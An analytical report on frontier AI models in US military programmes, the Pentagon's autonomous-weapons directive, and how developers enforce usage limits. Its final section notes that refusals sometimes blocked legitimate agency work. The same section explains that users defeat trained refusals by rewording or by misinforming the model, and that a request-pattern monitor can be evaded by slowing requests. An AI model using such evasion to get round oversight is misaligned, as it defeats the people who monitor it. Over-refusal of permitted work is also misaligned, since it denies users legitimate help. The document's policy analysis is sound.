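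The product most military staff see is GenAI.mil, a platform the Pentagon launched in December 2025 to give its workforce chatbots and other AI tools on a secure but unclassified network. It initially offered Google's Gemini, and Google added AI agents in March 2026. OpenAI also agreed to supply the platform, on terms that lifted many of OpenAI's usual restrictions.

According to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, over 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil in its first five months, writing tens of millions of prompts and deploying hundreds of thousands of agents. That is only about 15 to 70 prompts per user, or roughly one to three a week. Probably a minority use the platform heavily and many have tried it only a few times. The department says the platform has cut many tasks "from months to days" but gives no examples.

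On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to put commercial AI on its classified networks. Oracle joined the list a few hours later. The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, which is for information classified as secret, and Impact Level 7, a less formal label for systems that hold more sensitive information.

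The department calls all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", which is a loose description. OpenAI and Google train frontier models, as does SpaceX through its subsidiary xAI. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle matter here mainly because they run data centres, and Nvidia because it makes the chips. Reflection is a start-up backed by Nvidia. It had not publicly released any model when US Senator Warren (2026) wrote to Secretary Hegseth in July to ask why the department had chosen it.

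It is also unclear how much the announcement changed on the day. A Pentagon spokesperson said some companies were already on contract while others were finalising the details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The department did not say when the models would become available or what it would pay. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said it had been "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". He was referring to Anthropic, which was not on the list, though its model Claude was already on classified networks. Having several suppliers protects the military against outages and price rises. It also means that if one company refuses to support some use, the military can still get the capability from another that accepts the department's standard of "lawful operational use".

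### From model to military user

Soldiers and analysts rarely deal with the company that trained the model they use. There can be several organisations between them and the developer, as with the Maven Smart System, the best-known route by which a frontier model has reached American combat operations.

After Google left Project Maven, Palantir took over the work, which has grown into a $13 billion programme with a lasting place in the defence budget, according to Tom's Hardware. The system began as a tool for sorting drone video and is now a command-and-control platform. Claude became one of its components. *Pentagon Broadens AI Partnerships With Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Oracle and Others* (Waters, 2026) describes the system as software that automates intelligence analysis, and reports that American forces have used it to support targeting in operations related to Iran.

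Anthropic, the developer, trained Claude and set the terms of its use. A cloud provider runs the model on computers approved for classified data, a role that Amazon Web Services took in the 2024 partnership. Palantir, the integrator, connects the model to the customer's data and builds the screens people work with. Military staff ask the model questions and read its answers, and commanders authorise any strike.

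Suppose an analyst asks which missile launchers near a certain city have moved since yesterday. In this kind of system, the integrator's software retrieves the recorded sightings and sends them to the model with the question and some standing instructions. The software then displays the model's answer, perhaps beside a map. The model receives only those records, so if a fuel truck has been recorded as a launcher, the answer may state the error as fact. The integrator strongly influences the result because it decides which records the model receives and whether the analyst can see them too.

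Each party in this chain may know only part of what happens in it. The developer knows how its model was tested but may not know what people ask it. The Next Web points out that on classified networks cut off from the internet, Google cannot see the questions, the answers or the decisions that follow. The integrator knows how the software works. Only the military knows what it struck and why, and even its investigators would need good records to trace a bad strike back to one sentence in a model's answer.

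Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in May 2026 that American forces had used the Maven Smart System in strike missions in Iran involving 13,000 targets over 38 days, according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), which cites Breaking Defense. That is an average of about 340 targets a day.

This rate does not prove that people approved strikes carelessly. If each target took an hour to analyse, 43 people working eight-hour shifts could finish a day's list, and American forces have far more analysts than that. Many of the targets may also have been fixed sites that planners had studied for years. But fewer people probably approved strikes than analysed targets. If five commanders had each spent 12 hours a day approving strikes, they would have had about ten minutes per target. How much judgement went into each strike depends on staffing and procedures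 that the Pentagon has not published.

Stanley's figure also doesn't measure what Claude did. The platform has many functions, and someone could have used Claude to summarise intercepted messages, to rank possible targets or for work unrelated to a particular strike. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that American forces also used Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, but Claude's role there is similarly unclear.

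### Distance from killing

These programmes differ in how many human decisions normally come between a model's output and someone's death. The number is highest for office tasks, such as drafting a memo. Intelligence analysis describes what is happening, for example by counting the vehicles at a base. In target nomination, the software proposes something to strike. Mission planning settles when and how to strike it, and with which weapons. In weapon control, the software moves, aims or fires the weapon.

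The table gives the work closest to killing that public evidence supports for each programme.

| Programme | AI developer involved | Closest documented work |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | Google, OpenAI | Office tasks |
| OpenAI's 2025 contract | OpenAI | Office tasks and cyber defence |
| Project Maven, 2017 to 2019 | Google | Analysis of drone footage that could feed targeting |
| Claude in national security agencies | Anthropic | Intelligence analysis and operational planning |
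| Maven Smart System | Anthropic, through Palantir | Support for targeting; Claude's share unknown |
| May 2026 agreements | OpenAI, Google, xAI and others | Support for military decisions, without details |
| Counter-drone partnership with Anduril | OpenAI | Detecting and assessing aerial threats for air defence |
| Drone swarm challenge | xAI, OpenAI | Turning spoken orders into instructions for drones |

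Most of the documented work is in the upper half of the table. The exceptions deserve more attention than their number suggests, but closeness to a weapon is only a rough guide to danger. A bad intelligence summary can lead to a missile hitting the wrong building even when several people have approved the strike, while a program that steers a gun against incoming drones may never endanger anyone. Cyber operations, which Amodei lists among Claude's uses, are hard to place in the table because the same skills can protect a hospital's network or switch off a city's power.

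In December 2024 OpenAI and Anduril, an American weapons maker, said they would work together on defences against drones, combining OpenAI's models with Lattice, Anduril's software platform. They wanted to improve anti-drone systems' ability to "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time", according to ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), a reposted press release. OpenAI's models would be trained on Anduril's records of drone threats, which goes beyond selling access to a finished model.

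This is close to weapon control, since the last step in air defence is often to shoot something down, but it is further from killing people, since a drone has no crew. The press release mentions crewed aircraft among the threats that allied forces face, but says the partnership will focus on uncrewed ones. It says only that the partners will "explore" how models could combine urgent data and reduce the burden on operators, and does not say that a model would decide when to fire.

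Some OpenAI employees doubted that the company's work with Anduril would stay defensive, The Decoder reports, citing the Washington Post. Management answered that the collaboration covered only defensive systems. The employees had reason for doubt, because Anduril also makes armed drones, and software that recognises a flying object can help to attack it as well as defend against it. But the public evidence shows a defensive project.

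### The drone swarm challenge

The clearest case of AI developers seeking work near weapons is a Pentagon contest for voice-commanded drone swarms. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military, announced the contest on 13 January 2026, with up to $100 million in awards (*DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). DIU's partners were the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), part of Special Operations Command.

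An "orchestrator" is software that turns a commander's instructions, given by voice, text or touch, into commands for many vehicles at once. At present each drone usually needs its own trained operator. The organisers wanted an ordinary service member to be able to tell a group of boats to take up a formation, or to hold position and save battery unless a threat crossed a certain line. The contest was to run for six months in five phases, moving from software to live vehicles. Later phases called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally for "launch to termination". A defence official said in the announcement that the technology would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness of these systems", so the organisers had uses beyond reconnaissance in mind.

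Most of what is known about the entrants comes from Bloomberg, which relied on unnamed people and on documents its reporters had reviewed. The fullest accounts are ThePrint's *Anthropic made pitch in $100 million autonomous drone swarm contest* (2026) and UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, both republished from Bloomberg.

| Company | Result | Reported role |
|---|---|---|
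| SpaceX and xAI | Selected | Work across the whole project |
| OpenAI | Partner in two selected bids | Translating voice commands into digital instructions |
| Google | Selected, withdrew on 11 February 2026 | Not reported in detail |
| Anthropic | Applied, not selected | Translating a commander's intent and coordinating a fleet of drones |
| Palantir | Selected | Not reported in detail |

SpaceX and xAI have the broadest reported role. Elon Musk, who controls both, signed a 2015 open letter warning about autonomous weapons, so their entry was as marked a reversal as Google's.

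OpenAI's role was much narrower. Two people told Bloomberg that its technology would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting (*OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial*, 2026). OpenAI said that any support would stay within its usage policies. One of the two bids came from Applied Intuition, a defence contractor that makes autonomous vehicles.

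Google told the Pentagon that it lacked the resources to continue. According to records reviewed by Bloomberg, the decision followed an internal ethics review, and several of the employees involved were disappointed. Both explanations could be true. If the review was decisive, Google still applied some limit on weapons a year after it deleted its public one, but outsiders could no longer see what that limit was.

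Anthropic's bid is the most surprising because the company submitted it while arguing with the Pentagon about autonomous weapons. A person familiar with the proposal said that Claude would have taken no part in autonomous targeting or weapons decisions, and that a human could have monitored and stopped the system. Anthropic also wanted a joint research programme on developing and testing autonomous weapons safely. The bid is consistent with the company's stated position, which rules out weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely" while today's models remain unreliable. Some versions of the swarm would still have met the Pentagon's own definition of an autonomous weapon, which includes drones that pick their own targets even if someone watching can stop them.

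The contest's technical guidance also gives some reason to doubt the assurance that a person could intervene. Companies had to design for unreliable communications, because jamming or terrain might cut the link. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) reported that, according to the guidance, the software might eventually have to run "in a disconnected, edge environment", meaning on the vehicles themselves without access to a data centre. The organisers also asked for displays that would prevent "false assumptions of control", which could show a commander that the swarm was out of reach but could not restore control.

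Whether translating orders counts as controlling a weapon depends on how specific the orders are. If an officer marks three tanks on a map and says "attack these", the language model translating the order has almost no choices to make. If the officer says "clear the road to the bridge", the order doesn't specify which objects are in the way or what clearing them involves. If the model determines this, it is choosing targets, whatever the contract calls its role. Several defence officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should only translate commands, not control how drones behave. In practice, this limit would hold only if commanders gave specific orders or other software rejected vague ones.

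There seems to be no public announcement of a winner, but the Pentagon plans to spend far more on such systems. It asked Congress to raise DAWG's budget from $225 million to about $55 billion for fiscal year 2027, though the request covers much more than language models.

### Whether a frontier model has decided to attack

Company statements, official documents and press reports about these programmes describe models that analyse, plan and translate, with people responsible for any strike. None describes a frontier model making the decision to attack. Hegseth told Congress in the spring of 2026 that humans make lethal decisions. The Congressional Research Service found in April that no frontier model was publicly known to be operating within an autonomous weapon.

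Accounts of the same weapons test can differ on whether a person or a drone chose the targets. On 8 January 2026 the Pentagon filmed a "Swarm Forge" experiment in which one drone led three others in an attack on three simulated tanks. The narrator of the official video said that the leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, the contractor whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Both descriptions could be accurate if a person chose the tanks and the leader drone then found them with its camera, but someone who saw only the video would think that the drone had chosen them. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a frontier model was involved.

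The lack of a documented case of a model choosing targets is only moderate evidence that it hasn't happened. If a model did so on a classified network, the developer might not know, and the department would have little reason to disclose it. Still, large models are too slow and too bulky for the final seconds of an attack, and officials have voiced doubts about putting generative AI into weapons. More likely, a model has shaped a list of targets that people then approved, perhaps quickly. In that case, a person would have made the formal decision, but the model would have done part of the choosing.

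In her July letter, Warren asked Hegseth for the text of all eight agreements announced in May and whether their terms were identical. She also asked whether the department used AI "as part of target selection at any stage", with which tools, and how it checked their accuracy. Warren read the department's slogan "decision superiority" as a sign that it meant to use the new models to choose targets, but the slogan is weak evidence of that. Stanley's remarks about Maven are better evidence because they confirm that an AI platform supported strikes on thousands of targets. They do not show which models contributed to which step, how often the models were wrong or how often people overruled them.

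Secrecy matters most after something goes wrong. On 28 February 2026 an explosion at a school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed at least 165 people. Experts told the Associated Press that a munition filmed striking a compound metres from the school was probably an American Tomahawk cruise missile, and a US official said anonymously that the United States had very likely carried out the strike. Fudan University's analysts declined to blame AI, because no public evidence shows that Maven or any particular model contributed. An outdated list of targets compiled by people could have produced the same result. To establish whether AI played a part, investigators would need to know where the target came from, how old the information was, what any software recommended and how long the people who approved the strike spent checking it.

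## What United States law and policy require of human control

When a developer allows the Pentagon "all lawful uses" of its models, the law sets the limits. No United States statute bans autonomous weapons or requires a person to approve each attack. The law of war restricts what commanders may do with any weapon. Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in much more detail, but it is the Pentagon's own policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it or waive parts of it.

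### What the law of war forbids

The law of war forbids attacks aimed at civilians, attacks that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, and attacks likely to harm civilians out of proportion to the expected military advantage. Commanders must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians. These rules apply whatever the weapon. A commander would break them by sending an autonomous drone into a crowded market, just as by shelling it, but probably not by sending the same drone against a tank column in an empty desert.

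Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires parties to determine before using a new weapon whether it would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Department of Defense's directive similarly requires lawyers to check every planned purchase or modification of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon against domestic and international law.

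A legal review can stop a weapon that nobody could ever aim lawfully. It is less useful for one that is lawful in a desert but unlawful in a town, because lawyers review the weapon before a commander chooses where to use it. Retraining the software could also change what a weapon attacks, but the directive does not specify how much retraining counts as a "modification" that needs a new legal review.

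### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government called the term flexible and explained that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. "The use of force" covers more than the choice of a target, including the decision to launch a weapon over a certain area at a certain time. A commander may therefore satisfy the rule without knowing what the weapon will hit.

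Neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires a human in the decision cycle to authorize an engagement. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that Pentagon policy did require this. "He is simply wrong," CSIS wrote, referring to the 2012 version. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports the Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop, which may describe current practice even though the directive does not require it.

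A reasonable argument for a flexible standard is that requiring a person to approve every shot would outlaw the automatic mode of guns like the Phalanx, which have to react faster than people can. But a flexible standard also makes it hard to show that a particular weapon violates it. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

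### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive's main safeguard is a review by three senior officials, who must all approve a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

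Four kinds of weapon are exempt. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at a formation of tanks that the crew chose | No | Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles near a crewed ship | No | Local defence against objects |
| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed boat on a mission | No | Defence of a deployed vehicle against objects |
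| Jammer that disables enemy drones by itself | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |
| Supervised gun that fires on people approaching a base | Yes | The defensive exemptions cover only objects |
| Drone that searches a road and attacks any tank it finds | Yes | No exemption fits |

Formal development starts only after engineers have reduced the main technical risks and completed a preliminary design, and "fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A laboratory or an entrant in a prize contest can therefore build and fly a prototype before any review and without senior approval.

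The directive also excludes cyber capabilities and any system that is not a weapon. These exclusions probably cover most of what AI developers sell to the Pentagon. If a language model ranks possible targets and an officer approves one, the model is not a weapon system and the missile is semi-autonomous, so neither requires review by the three officials.

The 2023 revision expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flow chart and a working group to help programmes through the review. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision imposed no major new limits and turned a vague review into a procedure that officials could follow.

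### A drone that hunts after losing its radio link

Suppose the Army wants a small armed drone. A pilot steers it over a video link and picks each target. If jamming cuts the link, the drone searches on its own for up to 20 minutes, within a rectangle of ground the crew marked before launch, and dives at the first vehicle its software classifies as a military truck.

The drone needs senior review. It behaves like a semi-autonomous weapon while the link is working, but the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those with no autonomous mode. The crew does not select the trucks by marking the rectangle, because under the directive a type of vehicle is not a selected group of targets. The defensive exemptions don't fit a drone that hunts unsupervised. The drone would still need review if the Army bought a piloted version first and added the hunting mode in a software update.

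The Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09* (2012) required designers to make sure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform would not pick new targets if it lost communications. The 2023 version has no such sentence. The practical difference is small, because a drone that does pick new targets counts as autonomous and needs review by the three officials. Still, nothing in the current directive requires a drone to stop when it loses communications.

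Before development, the officials must verify that the design allows appropriate human judgement. The Army would argue that the commander exercises that judgement by choosing the rectangle, the time limit and the type of target. The officials might accept this for an empty stretch of front line but not for a ring road around a city. They also have to consider the risk to civilian lorries. The share of correct alarms would depend heavily on how many of the vehicles in the rectangle were military, and the directive sets no minimum for that share.

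The officials must then apply the rule closest to a requirement for shutdown control. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". A drone without a link cannot obtain that input, so it would have to fly home, land or crash somewhere harmless when the 20 minutes ran out.

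But losing the link does not by itself trigger this rule. If the commander intended the drone to keep searching for and attacking targets without the link, doing so complies with the rule. The rule also works only if the drone detects that it has exceeded its limits. If a jammer blocked satellite navigation as well as the radio, the drone could drift outside the rectangle while its software still calculated that it was inside. And if the drone misidentified a school bus as a military truck, it could hit the bus while within its limits of time and place, and its software would detect no reason to stop.

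Testing might reveal some of these problems. The Army would have to test the drone in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, using jamming, camouflage and decoys. Testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior" and check that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data. After changes, they must test again to confirm that critical safety features still work. Retesting could be a heavy burden in a war like Ukraine's, where small models need constant updates. The standard for passing is "sufficient confidence", and the directive leaves minimum thresholds of risk and reliability to the under secretary for research.

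Before the military fields the drone, the officials must confirm that operators have clear procedures to "activate and deactivate system functions". The crew can switch off the hunting mode before launch but not after the link fails. The drone must also satisfy the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI. One of them, "governable", requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that acts in unintended ways.

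The principle does not specify who must be able to deactivate a system, or how quickly. On a strict reading, the drone fails because nobody can switch it off once it is hunting, but on a looser reading it passes because the timer disengages it and commanders can ground the rest of the fleet. The Pentagon would probably prefer the looser reading, since the strict one would also rule out any AI-guided missile that its crew cannot recall. The drone could therefore pass both reviews with its hunting mode intact.

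Approval would cover only the drone the officials reviewed. If the Army later wanted it to hunt people instead of trucks, or to hunt in a city, the change would probably be large enough to require a new review.

### Waivers and secrecy

The Army might also avoid the senior review. In cases of "urgent military need", any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive it. The waiver clause covers only the senior review, so the Army would still have to test the drone, review its legality and design it for human judgement, but the three officials would no longer check that it had done so. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver.

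Outsiders can't tell how well the review works. Human Rights Watch noted that the Congressional Research Service found in 2019 that no weapon was known to have gone through it. Before the 2023 revision, the defence scholar Michael Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. This could mean the Pentagon was building no such weapons, or that its programmes stayed within the exemptions. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that reviews had started, according to an official, but that the department would not discuss any particular weapon.

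Congress has mostly imposed reporting requirements. The defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive, and the act for 2025 requires annual reports on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Legislative text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and bills, provides for notice of each waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration. None of these measures limits what the Pentagon may approve.

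### The orders of January and June 2026

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy in a memorandum to senior leaders and commanders, under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). According to Defense One (2026), the strategy requires the department's contracts for AI services to include "any lawful use" language. Because the law permits autonomous weapons, such a clause leaves the directive as the main specific check on them.

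The strategy may also weaken that check. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reported that it set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. Directive 3000.09 is non-statutory, so the board may be able to waive parts of it, although the directive's own waiver procedure may take precedence. Nothing public shows that the board has done so. The strategy also redefined "responsible AI" under the slogan "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The directive relies on the department's earlier responsible AI policy, so it is unclear which standards a reviewer should now apply.

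President Trump's order of 5 June, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), directed the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It replaced a Biden administration national security memorandum and requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". "Controllability" means the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. That could include switching the system off, but the definition, unlike the "governable" principle, does not mention deactivation.

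The order also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. An army has good reason to want this, because a supplier that could switch off its software during a battle would be dangerous. But the requirement removes one of the four kinds of shutdown control, the supplier's ability to cut off a model, and leaves the decision to the government.

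The order gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required annual reviews after that. Its stated aim was the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and it did not say that the update should loosen the rules. But the law firm Crowell & Moring warned clients that the update could radically change the American approach (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). The privacy group EPIC thought the order paid only "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026).

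The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without releasing it. The latest public version is from 2023.

### Whether to change the definitions

The best argument for new definitions is that the present ones focus on the weapon, while much of the targeting now happens in separate software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software "kill chain", the sequence of programs used to find and strike a target, as a weapon system. Suppose one program spots a vehicle, another ranks it as a target and a third assigns a missile. An officer then approves the strike in ten seconds. Under the directive, the officer counts as having selected the target, so the missile is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. Under a broader definition, the three officials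 would have to examine the programs that did most of the selecting. Tan prefers a more limited update rather than an overhaul.

A broad definition of a weapon, however, could also cover maps, databases and translation tools, because they contribute to strikes too. The officials would then have to review so many systems that they could not examine each one closely. The Pentagon could avoid this by keeping the current definition and extending the testing duties to software that nominates targets.

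In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. He also asked whether the department had assessed efforts by adversaries to cause or exploit accidents so that allies would withdraw access to bases and airspace (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) noted that the department had still disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons. Any revision is therefore hard to judge, because critics cannot identify a weapon that was wrongly allowed or delayed under the current definitions.

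An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argued that no definition would be enough and that the Pentagon should build human control into the systems (*Trump’s AI mandate*). This is a sensible aim, but a rule requiring such controls would still need to define the systems it covers.

### The Senate's rules and the new command

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed writing some of these controls into law. Its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, would make the directive's review process a legal requirement, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon could then not abolish the review by rewriting its own policy. The draft would also require systems to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. A new repository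 would collect reports of failures and near misses.

Read strictly, these rules could forbid the Army's imagined drone, because nobody can supervise it or intervene after the link fails. That would be a much bigger change than writing the current review into law. But the committee also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it may not have intended that reading. An Army lawyer could also argue that the timer is a method of termination.

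The draft contains one outright ban, on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It omits a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The draft also assigns much of the checking of weapons to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

The committee's Republican majority accepted these provisions, most of which came from a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. A committee draft becomes law only if both chambers agree on a final bill and the president signs it, and there seems to be no public record that the autonomy provisions have got that far.

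The same draft recommended a command for robotics and autonomous systems. On 30 September Hegseth announced his own version, an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It is meant to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Hegseth had already ordered a single manager for unmanned systems in the summer (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*).

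Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that a one-page memo of 30 November set deadlines for the command. The project's leaders planned to consult Congress on its powers by 31 December, send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command initially operating by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authorization in law. If Congress does not act, according to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

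The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. The mission statement Vincent quotes does not mention human control, but it is short, and other rules might well cover that. Under the present directive, the new commander could use autonomous weapons only in the ways the senior officials had approved. But Hegseth also wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which could include buying weapons. The directive makes the heads of the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for designing, testing and legally reviewing weapons. The new combatant command is not on that list, so if it bought its own weapons, the Pentagon would need to add it to make clear who was responsible for those checks.

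## How a developer's limits on military use are enforced

US law allows autonomous weapons, so an AI developer that wants to keep its models out of them has to rely on its own safeguards. It can train a model to refuse, run software that monitors or blocks requests, write limits into the contract, or keep the model on computers it controls. Two arrangements with the Pentagon are public in enough detail to compare.

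One covers Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. The Pentagon has used it since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, and Anthropic announced it that June (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The best source on its safeguards is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), an August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit over its supply chain label. The ruling's technical findings come largely from Anthropic's executives, but the government did not dispute them, even though it had good reason to.

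The other is OpenAI's agreement of 27 February 2026 to put its models on classified networks. The company described its safeguards in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and published a few clauses, but not the whole contract. No court has examined that account.

### Training a model to refuse

A developer trains refusals into a model before delivery, for example by fine-tuning it on requests it should turn down. The refusals are then part of the weights, so they work even on a classified network that the developer cannot reach.

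A model's only information about a request is the text and images it receives. If a program sends it a list of vehicles to rank as targets, the request looks the same whether an officer will study the ranking for an hour or another program will pass the top entry straight to a drone. Amodei made this argument in a memo to Anthropic's staff on the day OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, he wrote that a model does not know whether there is a human in the loop, and that users can often get past a refusal just by misinforming it about the data.

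Persistence also helps a user get past refusals. If a model refuses 95% of prohibited requests and each rewording has an independent chance of success, someone who tries ten versions will get at least one answer 40% of the time. (These numbers are illustrative. Real attempts are not independent, but users can also learn from each refusal.)

Refusals can block legitimate work too. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Armed forces have the same problem, because a model that won't discuss weapons is of little use to an intelligence analyst.

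This may be why the Pentagon wanted a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found the phrase in contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. OpenAI says that it rejected the wording in a draft and that the signed contract omits it. The papers are not marked as a draft, and a form that both sides signed on 6 February shows that OpenAI accepted some version of the same amendment. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the phrase was final but withdrew the confirmation hours later. The papers are good evidence that the Pentagon asked for the phrase, but they don't establish whether the contract OpenAI signed included it.

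### Monitoring and blocking requests

A developer can also run classifiers, which Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes as small models that monitor a large one and can block some of its actions. A monitoring system can compare many requests, so it might detect patterns that a model answering one question cannot. For example, if a thousand targeting questions arrived in the same format a few seconds apart, day and night, probably nobody would be reading the answers. Detecting this helps only if someone sees the alert and has the power to act on it.

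Claude Gov has only a limited monitor. It records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything or change how the model behaves, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. If a military program used Claude Gov to choose targets, the monitor could rate every prompt as high-risk without Anthropic finding out. By contrast, the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene.

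OpenAI says it runs and updates its own classifiers on the Pentagon's system and keeps "full discretion" over its "safety stack", meaning the protective software around the model. If this works as described, OpenAI has much more control than Anthropic had, because it can detect and block prohibited uses. But some of this was still only planned. Days after the announcement, Connie LaRossa, OpenAI's US national security policy lead, said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". The parties had set aside three months to settle open questions, including technical safety mechanisms.

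The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reported that a 27 February amendment to the contract has a section on "System Oversight", all of which the government blacked out, so outsiders cannot tell who oversees the system or what that person may do.

OpenAI also promises that its own security-cleared staff will be "in the loop". The amendment allows OpenAI engineers to work at combatant commands and in other "warfighting support settings", where they help government employees use the system. They do not approve attacks, which is what "in the loop" usually means in debates about weapons. They might notice misuse, but their job is to support the customer rather than police it. OpenAI says cleared safety researchers will also take part, but does not say how many or what they will be able to see.

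In his memo, Amodei called safeguards like these "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military applications. He gave no measurement to support these figures. He was writing about a rival, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, and he later apologised for the memo, according to Fortune (2026).

Amodei's reasoning is more persuasive than his percentages. A classifier reads the same text as the model, so it can't tell whether a person will check the answer either. It might catch the machine-speed requests in the example above, but a user who knew about the check could send them more slowly. Amodei also dismissed a classifier that Palantir had offered both companies, saying that Palantir saw it as a way to placate unhappy employees. (A person familiar with OpenAI's plans said it was not working with Palantir on Pentagon projects.) Still, Claude Gov had less technical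 protection than OpenAI describes. Amodei's argument supports the explicit contractual bans that Anthropic wanted more than it supports the technology Anthropic supplied.

### Contract terms

To enforce a contract's limits on military use, someone has to find out how the system was used, show that this broke the terms and then seek a remedy, such as ending the agreement.

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon's platform partners was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court found that the policy was a "purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or directly see how the department used the model. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the company's tools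 had played a part in an American airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know.

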